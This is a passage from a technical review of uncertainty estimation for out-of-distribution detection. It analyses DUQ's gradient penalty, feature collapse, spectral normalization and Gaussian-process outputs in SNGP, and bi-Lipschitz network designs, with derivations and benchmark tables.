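where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The gradient is zero if the transformed features sit exactly on the centroid, because the last factor is then zero. It is also zero if the features have stopped responding to the input, because J(x) is then zero. In both cases the penalty is λ. (The gradient also fades when the features are very far from the centroid, but for training examples the classification loss makes that expensive.)

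The simplest case has one input variable, one feature and one class. Let f(x) = ax, let W_c be 1, and let u = |ax − e| be the distance from the centroid. Then

|dK/dx| = |a| (u/s²) exp(−u²/2s²)

The gradient's magnitude is largest at u = s, where it equals 6.07|a| for s = 0.1. It can therefore reach 1 only if |a| is at least 0.165, so the penalty excludes extractors with a smaller slope, including constant ones.

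With a = 1, the gradient has length 1 at a distance of about 0.01 from the centroid, where K is 0.995 and the classification loss is 0.005. It also has length 1 at a distance of about 0.25, but K is 0.04 there and the classification loss is 3.2, so training should favor the nearer point. An example can therefore satisfy the penalty with little classification loss by being slightly off its centroid, and the class as a whole can stay tightly clustered.

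Because DUQ averages over n coordinates, the minimum slope grows with √n, from 0.165 for a single coordinate to about 3.7 in a large network whose centroids have 512 values. With more than one coordinate, the slope is the factor by which W_c f(x) amplifies an input change, measured along the line from the centroid to the transformed features.

The penalty also limits steepness strongly but insensitivity only mildly. A gradient of zero incurs a penalty of λ, which is the most that any degree of collapse can incur. With λ = 0.5, a completely insensitive network therefore incurs a penalty of only 0.5 per example. Any gradient longer than about 1.41 incurs more than λ, and a gradient of length 2 incurs 9λ. In the one-dimensional case with a = 1, an example at distance 0.1 from the centroid has a gradient of 6.07 and a penalty of about 1,280λ.

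### Directions that the penalty leaves free

The sum of the kernel scores is a single number, so it has a single gradient at each input. A gradient of length 1 means that the sum changes when the input moves along the gradient, but it doesn't require the features to change when the input moves at right angles to it. "Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network" acknowledges this, calling its explanation speculative and saying that, mathematically, collapse would still seem possible.

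In the two-variable example, the extractor f(x1, x2) = sign(x1) has a gradient of zero at every training point, so the penalty discourages it. But the penalty still allows a collapsed extractor that computes a sloping function of x1 and ignores x2, because its gradient can have length 1, all of it due to x1.

This gap is much wider for images than for the crescents. Points in a plane can move in two independent directions, and the gradient covers one of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 3,071 independent directions remain unconstrained. The problem is that the penalty does not train the feature extractor to preserve differences that the score does not already reflect. Flatness of the score is not in itself a problem, because any smooth scalar score is flat in nearly all directions at any point, whatever the training method.

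The one direction the network responds to also need not be meaningful. After scaling, the pixel values in each colour channel have a standard deviation of 1. A change of length 1, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each by only 0.018 standard deviations, which would be hard to see. A network could satisfy the penalty by reacting to such a faint pattern while ignoring the difference between a ship and a house number.

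The penalty has two further limits. First, training computes it only at training inputs, so the score can fall as the input moves away from a training image and then rise again further out. Second, the gradients of the class scores can cancel when the scores are summed. If an ambiguous example lies halfway between two centroids in the same space, moving it towards one centroid raises that class's score as fast as it lowers the other's. The gradient of the sum is then zero and the penalty is λ, even though the features respond fully to changes in the input.

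The penalty may still help in practice, but its formula guarantees no lower bound, so any help depends on how training responds to it. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) makes the same general criticism, that a network trained with such a penalty may not end up bi-Lipschitz and that there are no theoretical bounds on its constants.

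### Results on clothing and digits

The first image test used FashionMNIST for training and MNIST digits as OOD inputs. The network had three convolutional layers, and each experiment was repeated five times. To keep the test from being too easy, the OOD images were scaled in the same way as the training images, and the network's internal normalisation used fixed statistics from the training set. Otherwise, a batch containing only digits would have been detectable from its unusual averages, and such a batch is unlikely in practice.

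The table gives the mean and standard deviation for some of the penalty weights tested. NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, was a second OOD set.

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.933 ± 0.009 | 0.948 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.946 ± 0.018 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 0.946 ± 0.014 | 0.932 ± 0.009 |
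| 1.0 | 91.9% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.018 | 0.934 ± 0.006 |

The best penalty weight λ raised the AUROC on MNIST by 0.007, about the same as the variation between runs. From λ = 0.2 upwards, the score was lower than with no penalty. If collapse had been the main obstacle and the penalty had prevented it, increasing the weight should not have made detection worse. On NotMNIST, all the tested weights gave slightly higher average scores than no penalty, but the variation between runs was again as large as the gain.

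Most of DUQ's advantage on this task came from the distance-based output. A softmax network with the same architecture reached 0.843, and a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five such networks started from different random weights, reached 0.861. DUQ reached 0.948 even without the penalty. The only better method in the comparison, at 0.994, used generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves and take more computation to train.

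### Results on photographs and house numbers

The stronger evidence for the penalty comes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with street-view house numbers (SVHN) as OOD inputs.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| Softmax network | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| Ensemble of 3 softmax networks | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Ensemble of 5 softmax networks | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
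| Ensemble of 10 softmax networks | 0.941 |

The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC by 0.066, twice the larger of the two spreads. This brought DUQ level with an ensemble of three networks and put it 0.021 above a single softmax network. Most CIFAR-10 test pictures scored close to 1, while the scores for house numbers covered the whole range. The house numbers had moved away from the centroids on average, but many still scored as high as CIFAR-10 pictures.

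With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ensemble reached 95.2%. The researchers had expected sensitivity to reduce accuracy somewhat.

In a test closer to real use, they mixed the CIFAR-10 and house-number test sets, rejected the most uncertain pictures, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction for a house number as wrong. Since house numbers made up most of the mixture, even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier could score only about 28% before rejecting anything. DUQ and an ensemble of five performed about equally well. When the test used clothing and digits instead, DUQ did better than the ensemble, although the ensemble was 1.2 points more accurate on clothing.

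It is unclear which side of the penalty produced the gain on CIFAR-10, because the published comparison covers only the two-sided penalty and no penalty. The one-sided version, which only limits steepness, was tested only on the two moons dataset, so limiting steepness alone might account for some or all of the gain. "Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network" suggests that the penalty may counteract the pull of varied images onto one centroid, but it does not measure how the features changed.

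DUQ's advantage over softmax is also uncertain. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) retrained DUQ on CIFAR-10 for *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. They used a ResNet-18, a length scale of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the original settings. With CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes, as the OOD set, DUQ averaged an AUROC of 0.857 over three runs, against 0.872 for an ordinary softmax network. On four less similar sets, including the house numbers, DUQ averaged 0.902 and softmax 0.912. The difference on CIFAR-100 is several times the variation between runs, while the difference on the other sets is within it. The benchmark didn't include DUQ without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty helped.

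DUQ can also be hard to train in new settings. Hofman and colleagues tested it in active learning, where a classifier repeatedly chooses which examples to have labelled. On a dataset of letters described by a few numerical measurements, DUQ's accuracy averaged 20% over the rounds, while an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples averaged 93%. Several other methods did as badly on this dataset, so the gradient penalty is not necessarily the cause. However, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes its DUQ networks' failure to converge on CIFAR-100 to the penalty.

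### Choosing the penalty weight

The OOD inputs used for the final test can't also be used to choose λ, because a real detector will not have seen the inputs it has to reject. With labelled examples of them, it would be easier to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Validation accuracy is no guide either, since the penalty tends to lower it. (For the length scale, the authors did use validation accuracy, with λ set to zero.)

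For FashionMNIST, the paper chose the penalty weight λ by AUROC on NotMNIST and then tested on MNIST. It reports that the same λ was best on both sets. But λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 had the same average AUROC on NotMNIST to three decimals, and they scored 0.955 and 0.932 on MNIST. The selection rule could as easily have picked λ = 0.5, which made detection worse than using no penalty.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used no OOD data to choose λ. Instead, it used the AUROC for how well the uncertainty score separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 validation images from misclassified ones. This led to λ = 0.5, which also worked well on house numbers. The method suits cases where no realistic OOD examples exist in advance, such as scans that show a new disease. However, misclassified images are mostly ambiguous or noisy members of known classes, and a network could be suitably uncertain about them but still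 map unfamiliar objects onto a centroid. The method's success on one pair of datasets is encouraging, but there is no general reason to expect it.

### Cost and alternatives

The penalty makes training about four times slower because it contains a gradient with respect to the input, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty, 103 seconds for DUQ with it, and 105 seconds for an ensemble of five networks. The penalty isn't needed at test time, when DUQ was about 25% slower than a softmax network and about four times faster than the ensemble.

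Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried replacing the penalty with an invertible feature extractor, which worked well on the crescents. An invertible network can't reduce the number of values from layer to layer, so on images it needs a great deal of memory, and they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. They concluded that reducing the dimension is an important part of why image classifiers work.

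They also considered penalising the gradients of the features, or of each kernel score separately, which would seem to address collapse more directly. Computing these gradients exactly takes roughly one backward pass per output, or 512 passes for 512 features. They instead estimated the overall size of the Jacobian from random combinations of the outputs, but the estimates were noisy and the results on the crescents were inconsistent. Using the same random combination for a whole minibatch helped on the crescents but not on larger datasets. They kept the penalty on the sum of the kernel scores because it gave better results, though they admitted that this is not the obvious place for it.

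Even an exact penalty on the features would not necessarily have prevented feature collapse. The overall size of a Jacobian adds up the sensitivity in all directions, so high sensitivity in one direction can offset zero sensitivity in the others. For example, the extractor f(x1, x2) = x1 has a Jacobian of size exactly 1 but does not depend on x2. To exclude such cases, a penalty would have to control the smallest sensitivity rather than the total.

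Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced the penalty with a feature extractor whose construction fixes both bi-Lipschitz constants. On the crescents, with a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 6, the region of certainty fitted the data more tightly than DUQ's. On FashionMNIST, averaged over five runs, their version raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 for MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 for NotMNIST, with slightly higher accuracy. But they set the lower bound to zero and the upper bound to 3 for this experiment, so a guaranteed minimum of sensitivity, the part of the condition that prevents collapse, can't explain the improvement. Their DUQ baseline was also much weaker than the original, which had reached 0.955 on MNIST.

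### Does the penalty push residual blocks towards the identity?

Liu and colleagues raised a different objection in 2020. Many image networks, including ResNet-18, consist of residual blocks, which compute f(x) = x + g(x), where g(x) is a learned change to the input x. Liu and colleagues argue that forcing the gradient of f to have length 1 during training can push g towards zero. The block then returns its input unchanged and contributes nothing to classification.

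In one dimension, the argument is sound for a penalty on the block itself. The slope of f is 1 + g′(x), and it equals 1 only if g′(x) is zero. (It can also equal −1, if g′(x) is −2, but a block that starts out close to the identity is unlikely to end up there.)

DUQ's penalty, however, applies to the kernel scores at the end of the network rather than to the block, so blocks other than the identity can also meet its target of 1 for the kernel sum. In the one-dimensional calculation, the identity corresponds to a = 1, but any slope of at least 0.165 in absolute value allows a gradient of length 1 at some distance from the centroid. With g(x) = 2x, for example, the slope is 3 and the gradient has length 1 at a distance of about 0.003. In a network with many blocks, the penalty depends only on their combined effect, so one block can amplify a change that another reduces.

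The experiments also suggest that the residual blocks did more than pass their inputs through nearly unchanged, since networks with such blocks would be unlikely to classify images so accurately. DUQ with a ResNet-18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the wide residual network that Liu and colleagues trained with DUQ for their own comparison reached 94.7%. This evidence is indirect because neither group reports how much the blocks changed their inputs.

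The penalty is very large for steep gradients, so a large λ restricts what the network can compute, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Spectral normalization, which Liu and colleagues proposed instead, has the same trade-off. They note that setting the limit on the weights too low can reduce a residual block to the identity.

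## Spectral normalization and bi-Lipschitz networks (2020 to 2026)

DUQ's gradient penalty only encourages a network to respond to its input. Spectral normalization limits the weights directly, and in a network of residual blocks, a tight enough limit guarantees that different inputs keep different features. In 2020, Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalization with a distance-based output layer in SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). Practical image classifiers do not meet the conditions for this guarantee, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why SNGP often detects OOD inputs well.

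### The argument for distance awareness

A classifier can learn from its training data how labels depend on familiar inputs, but it learns nothing about the labels of OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses those labels to maximize the loss. They then solve a minimax problem, which means finding the prediction that minimizes this maximum loss.

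Suppose the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct label. For an OOD input, the adversary picks the label with the lowest predicted probability. If a classifier with ten classes gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, its loss is 6.8. Equal probabilities limit the loss to 2.3, and no other prediction has a better worst case. For familiar inputs, the classifier should keep the prediction it has learned. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

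p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x is in-distribution) + (1/K) · P(x is OOD)

Here K is the number of classes and p_in is the learned prediction. To use this formula, a network has to estimate how likely an input is to be in-distribution. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network's uncertainty must grow with the input's distance from the training data, a property they call distance awareness.

The last step is weaker than the rest because the proof shows that the probability of being in-distribution matters, and distance is only one way to estimate it. The 2020 paper also defines distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all training inputs. If half the training inputs lie at −1 and half at +1, the empty midpoint has an average squared distance of 1, while each training input has 2. A detector that followed this definition would therefore be more certain between the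 two groups than on the training data. SNGP's output layer avoids this because it gives the most weight to nearby training examples.

Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. In the longer 2022 journal version, Liu and colleagues give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier with a "truck" class. Giving "truck" a higher probability would be more sensible than giving all classes equal probability.

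### A Gaussian process as the output layer

A Gaussian process treats the function that computes a class score as random. Before training, it assumes that the scores of any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. In SNGP, the covariance between two scores is an RBF kernel of the features:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / 2)

Inputs with nearby features should therefore have similar scores. After training, an input whose features are close to those of training examples gets a score like theirs, with a small variance. If its features are far from all of theirs, every kernel value is near zero and the training data provide almost no information about it, so its score has a mean near zero and nearly its full initial variance. A Gaussian process compares an input with all the training examples, while DUQ compares it with one centroid per class.

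To make this comparison, an exact Gaussian process with N training examples has to invert an N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ operations, or about 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For classification, the result also has no exact formula, so SNGP uses two approximations.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an inner product of D fixed cosines:

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W f(x) + b)

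The entries of W are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π; both stay fixed during training. For one row w of W, one angle b, and two feature vectors u and u′, the average of 2 cos(w·u + b) cos(w·u′ + b) over b is cos(w·(u − u′)). The average of that cosine over w is exp(−‖u − u′‖²/2), which is the kernel. The inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the average of such products over D rows, so it approaches the kernel as D grows. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024 for images. The score of class k is φ(x)·β_k, and only the weights β_k are trainable, so the Gaussian process becomes a linear layer on top of fixed cosines.

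The Laplace approximation supplies the variance. It treats β_k as normally distributed around its trained value, with a covariance matrix C_k that depends on the curvature of the loss:

C_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training example i. The score's variance for an input x is φ(x)ᵀ C_k φ(x), so each training example lowers the variance for inputs with similar features. The sum needs only one pass through the training data, at the end of training. The variance depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on distance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but about 0.01 for p = 0.99, so an example near a decision boundary lowers the variance about 25 times as much as one the network classifies confidently.

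In the journal version, SNGP divides the scores by √(1 + (π/8) · variance) before the softmax, which moves the probabilities closer together when the variance is high. Prediction takes one pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 version took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network, 8.68 for DUQ and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### Spectral normalization and the residual-block bound

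SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep the feature extractor from discarding differences that the output layer needs. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

Computing this value exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. Starting with a vector v of length 1, each iteration computes

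u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

These steps turn v towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ gives the estimate λ. For example, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and let v start halfway between the two axes. The estimate is 2.24 at first and 2.98 after one iteration, while the true value is 3. SNGP then rescales the matrix if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c:

W ← cW / λ if λ > c; otherwise W stays the same.

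One iteration per training step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and implementations reuse v from the previous step. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the true norm may end up slightly above c.

In an ordinary layer, a limit on stretching does not prevent collapse, because a constant output also satisfies it. In a residual block, f(x) = x + g(x), the copy of x makes the difference. Suppose g stretches distances by a factor of at most a, with a < 1. By the triangle inequality,

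‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ = ‖(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))‖

≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

≥ (1 − a) ‖x − x′‖

The same inequality gives an upper bound of (1 + a) ‖x − x′‖ on the distance between the outputs. The block keeps at least a fraction 1 − a of the distance between any two inputs, because adding g(x) to the copy of x changes that distance by at most a fraction a.

In the earlier two-variable example, a block could drop x2 only if g subtracted all of it, which would require a = 1. With a = 0.9, the block can shrink x2 to no less than a tenth of its original size, so the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) remain at least 100 apart.

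In a network of m blocks, the factors multiply:

(1 − a)^m ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)^m ‖x − x′‖

Liu and colleagues used 12 blocks for the interlocking crescents. With 12 blocks and a = 0.9, the lower factor is 10⁻¹² and the upper factor is about 2,200. The guarantee therefore permits near-total collapse, because the features of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) could be only 10⁻⁹ apart. For features of size 1, 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a difference that small, so the computer could store identical features for both inputs.

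This is a worst case, in which all 12 blocks shrink the same difference as much as they can. Real networks may preserve distances much better, but the bound does not guarantee it. The bound is useful only when a is much smaller. To guarantee that at least half of every distance remains after 12 blocks, a can be no larger than about 0.056, so each block can change its input only slightly.

### Where practice departs from the proof

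Most image classifiers with spectral normalization lack this weak guarantee because they use limits above 1. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Postels and colleagues searched values from 1 to 15 for networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST and also chose 6. If a is 6, the lower factor 1 − a is negative, so the bound rules nothing out. For example, g(x) = −x has a spectral norm of 1 but makes f(x) = 0 for every input, so a single block can produce the trivial solution. In the wide residual network that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, g contains two convolutions, so with a limit of 6 on each, it could stretch distances by a factor of 36.

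Both groups chose the limit c by validation loss. This loss measures predictions only on inputs like the training data, so choosing by it can favor a loose limit even if a tighter one would detect OOD inputs better. In Postels and colleagues' experiments with MNIST and FashionMNIST, choosing by the same criterion gave DUQ's gradient penalty a weight of zero.

Keeping the spectral norm of each weight matrix below 1 would still not be enough to limit how much a network with batch normalization can stretch distances, because batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard spread. If the values in a channel have a standard deviation of 0.1, batch normalization multiplies them by 10 before applying a trainable scale. That factor of 10 can more than cancel a limit of 0.9 on the spectral norm of the preceding weights.

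The norm of a convolution is also harder to control than that of an ordinary matrix. A common shortcut is to arrange the filter's weights in a matrix and normalize that matrix. For example, a 3 × 3 single-channel filter with every weight equal to 1/3 has a norm of 1 when written as a row of nine numbers, but it turns a uniform image of brightness 1 into one of brightness 3, except at the edges. Liu and colleagues suggest that imprecise norms and batch normalization are likely why convolutional layers need a larger c to keep their accuracy.

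Finally, the proof requires each block's output to have as many values as its input, a condition stated in the journal version but not in the 2020 version. Image classifiers reduce the number of values across their layers, which, as explained earlier, rules out a lower bound for all possible images. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, note that work on this kind of uncertainty estimation, including the 2021 methods DUE and DDU, had overlooked the problem. Both methods use spectral normalization, DUE with a Gaussian process output and DDU with a Gaussian density output.

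Smith and colleagues also describe how to find inputs that collapse. A ResNet-18 that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features has at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change to the image leaves the features almost unchanged. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². Many small steps can therefore change the image a lot while barely changing its features, provided the steps don't cancel each other out.

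They tested a version of this search that needs less compute on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The search moved images by a distance of 4.47, or about 0.08 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. The features moved by 0.89 on average with a limit of 0.9, and by 0.71 with a limit of 6. The tighter limit gave a little more resistance, although the scale of the features may differ between the networks.

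Even a strict bound would apply to distances between pixel values, not to differences in meaning. Liu and colleagues argue in the journal version that it would still partly preserve differences in meaning, as long as the two distances differ by a limited factor. That factor can be large. For example, adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but can reverse the meaning. If the distance in meaning is 100 times the distance between the words, the lower bound is 100 times weaker relative to meaning.

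### The low-frequency explanation

The original proof does not apply to these networks, so Smith and colleagues looked for another reason the networks might avoid collapse. Their explanation divides an image into low frequencies, which describe gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail.

They first show that reducing resolution mainly removes fine detail. Any common downsampling layer is equivalent to a full-resolution operation followed by decimation, which keeps, for example, every second pixel in each direction. Stripes that alternate between black and white at every pixel become uniform because only one color remains. Patterns that change slowly enough survive, so two images that differ in their low frequencies still differ after decimation if the residual blocks have preserved that difference.

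A convolution strengthens or weakens each frequency separately, and batch normalization rescales a whole channel, so neither turns one frequency into another. A ReLU does turn one frequency into another, because it sets some pixels to zero and keeps others. Smith and colleagues prove that a ReLU cannot increase the low-frequency distance between two images if the low-frequency band contains at least as much of their difference as any other band of the same width.

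If this condition holds and g stretches distances by at most a < 1, the proof for a residual block also works for the low frequencies. With H for a filter that keeps only these,

‖H f(x) − H f(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖H x − H x′‖

This bound still holds after decimation. But the factors multiply from block to block, so with 12 blocks and a = 0.9 it also allows low-frequency differences to shrink to 10⁻¹² of their original size. The bound covers only coarse differences, so it does not prevent the network from mapping an unfamiliar object close to a familiar one when the two differ mainly in texture.

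The assumption about low frequencies often failed when Smith and colleagues tested it. In networks trained on FashionMNIST with a limit of 0.9, it held for 86% of the inputs but only 18% of the features after the first block. The expected result still held for every pair of images they tested when the limit was below 1: the low-frequency distance was smaller after g than before it. With higher limits there were some exceptions, especially in the first block of networks trained on MNIST.

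On CIFAR-10, however, this result held for every pair tested, even in networks without spectral normalization. It may help explain why residual networks preserve coarse differences, but it cannot explain what spectral normalization adds. The two images in each pair also came from the same dataset, whereas OOD detection depends on distances between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Smith and colleagues also measured OOD detection on CIFAR-10 with several limits:

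| Limit | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.933 ± 0.026 | 0.873 ± 0.006 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.006 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 ± 0.025 | 0.892 ± 0.005 |
| None | 95.5% | 0.956 ± 0.016 | 0.902 ± 0.006 |

The networks without spectral normalization had the highest average AUROC on both OOD sets. On house numbers, the differences were within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the networks with limits below 1, which come closest to satisfying the proof's conditions, did clearly worse than those with no limit. Their slightly lower accuracy may be part of the reason, since CIFAR-100 is hard to tell apart from the training data.

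Smith and colleagues prevented low-frequency collapse by inserting filters after every block to remove high frequencies. Their search then found no large low-frequency change that left the features nearly the same. But the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

### What each part of SNGP contributes

Liu and colleagues trained networks with each part of SNGP alone, with both and with neither, to separate the effects of the two parts. In the crescents experiment described earlier, only the network with both parts gave uncertain predictions away from the data. The table gives the journal version's AUROC results on larger tasks, averaged over ten runs. Each column heading lists the training data first and the OOD data second.

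| Network | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Gaussian process | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 |

On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process accounts for the whole improvement. Adding spectral normalization to it made no difference on CIFAR-100 and slightly lowered the score on house numbers. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with dropout at test time, ensembles, and AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of the images. Spectral normalization again lowered the score on house numbers each time, by 0.002 to 0.007.

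For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the effect was positive in all four comparisons, between 0.010 and 0.015. Each difference is at most about as large as the variation between runs, but the consistent sign suggests a small benefit. AugMix helped more, raising the AUROC of the Gaussian process network trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.964 to 0.978 for house numbers and from 0.902 to 0.927 for CIFAR-100.

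Spectral normalization looked better in the 2020 version, which measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 |

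Here each part helped, and the combination did best. The two versions' figures are not directly comparable, because they also used different uncertainty scores. The journal version used the highest softmax probability, while the 2020 version used the Dempster-Shafer score, K / (K + Σ_k exp(g_k)), where g_k is the score of class k. The Dempster-Shafer score reflects the overall size of the class scores, which the softmax cancels out. In a Gaussian process, that size should partly reflect distance from the data. Switching to the Dempster-Shafer score raised the AUROC of the journal version's SNGP on house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984. Spectral normalization may therefore help some scores more than others.

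The journal version shows the clearest benefit on language data. Liu and colleagues used BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. CLINC has 150 kinds of request, plus 1,500 requests that fit none of them and serve as OOD inputs. They also trained a small convolutional network to classify DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on sequences from 60 other classes.

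| Network | AUROC, CLINC | AUROC, bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.672 |

The CLINC figures are the same in both versions of the paper. Spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the Gaussian process network by 0.028 on CLINC and by 0.018 on bacteria. Both increases were larger than the variation between runs.

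However, the residual-block bound does not explain either gain. For CLINC, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to the dense layer that follows BERT's residual blocks, with a limit of 0.95. That layer does not add its input back to its output, so the limit prevents excessive stretching but not collapse. They did not constrain the residual blocks because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well and that further constraints could do harm. The bacteria network had no residual blocks, and its limit was 10.

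A smoother feature extractor may be useful for other reasons. Used alone, spectral normalization raised accuracy on the bacteria data from 84.4% to 85.6%, so it may have improved the features in general. On CLINC, it lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 95.4%, so better classification cannot be the reason there.

### Comparison with the gradient penalty

The 2020 paper compared SNGP with DUQ on CIFAR-10. SNGP had an AUPR of 0.990 on house numbers and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, against 0.973 and 0.854 for DUQ. It was also more accurate, at 95.9% against 94.7%. But the two methods have different output layers, so this comparison doesn't show which constraint on the feature extractor works better.

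The journal version gives a more direct test because it combined DUQ's gradient penalty with SNGP's Gaussian process output. The table shows the AUROC of networks that differ only in their constraint, with the training data again listed first.

| Constraint | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 |
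| Gradient penalty | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.777 |

The gradient penalty made house numbers harder to detect than they were with no constraint, while spectral normalization changed little. On CIFAR-100 the penalty also lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.3% to 79.7%. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty can make the training of deep residual networks unstable and restrict them too much on harder tasks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a gain on CIFAR-10, but their penalty acted on the sum of RBF kernels, so the two findings are compatible and suggest that the penalty's benefit depends on the output layer.

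### Networks with bi-Lipschitz constants set by construction

Spectral normalization constrains each layer separately, so the resulting bound for the whole network can be loose. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi demonstrate this with the function y = 50x. A network that can stretch distances by a factor of up to 50 should be able to fit this function perfectly, but a spectrally normalized network did so only when its nominal limit was about 100.

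In another test, networks learned a function that jumps by 1 at x = 0. The best fit is as steep as possible at the jump, so a network with a tight upper bound on its slope should reach that bound there. The network with spectral normalization reached 80% of the bound when it was set to 5, but only 33% when it was set to 50. BiLipNet, a 2024 design that combines special layers to guarantee both an upper and a lower bound, reached 98% and 7%. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network reached at least 99% in both cases. These tests concern the upper bound, but feature collapse depends on the lower one.

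Residual blocks with a < 1 also limit what a network can compute. With one input variable, each block has a slope between 1 − a and 1 + a, so its slope is always positive. No chain of such blocks, however long, can represent y = −x.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid multiplying bounds from layer to layer by setting both constants for the whole map, with two numbers α and β. Their network computes its output in four steps:

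1. A neural network G(y) computes a convex function, one that never curves downwards. Restricting some of its weights to non-negative values and using suitable activation functions ensures this.

2. Adding ‖y‖²/(2β) gives a function F(y) that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount.

3. For each input x, an optimisation finds the point y*(x) that maximises y · x − F(y). Because F has this minimum curvature, y* stretches distances by a factor of at most β.

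4. The output is f(x) = y*(x) + αx.

The resulting map satisfies

α ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (α + β) ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound holds because the inner product of y*(x) − y*(x′) with x − x′ is never negative, so adding y* cannot cancel the term αx. In a residual block, by contrast, g can cancel most of the copy of x.

With α = 2 and β = 4, for example, the lower factor is 2 and the upper factor is 6. If G is zero and there is one input variable, the optimisation gives y* = 4x, so f(x) = 6x. If G curves very steeply, y* hardly changes with x and the slope of f falls towards 2. Training can produce any slope between these extremes, so the output always changes when the input does.

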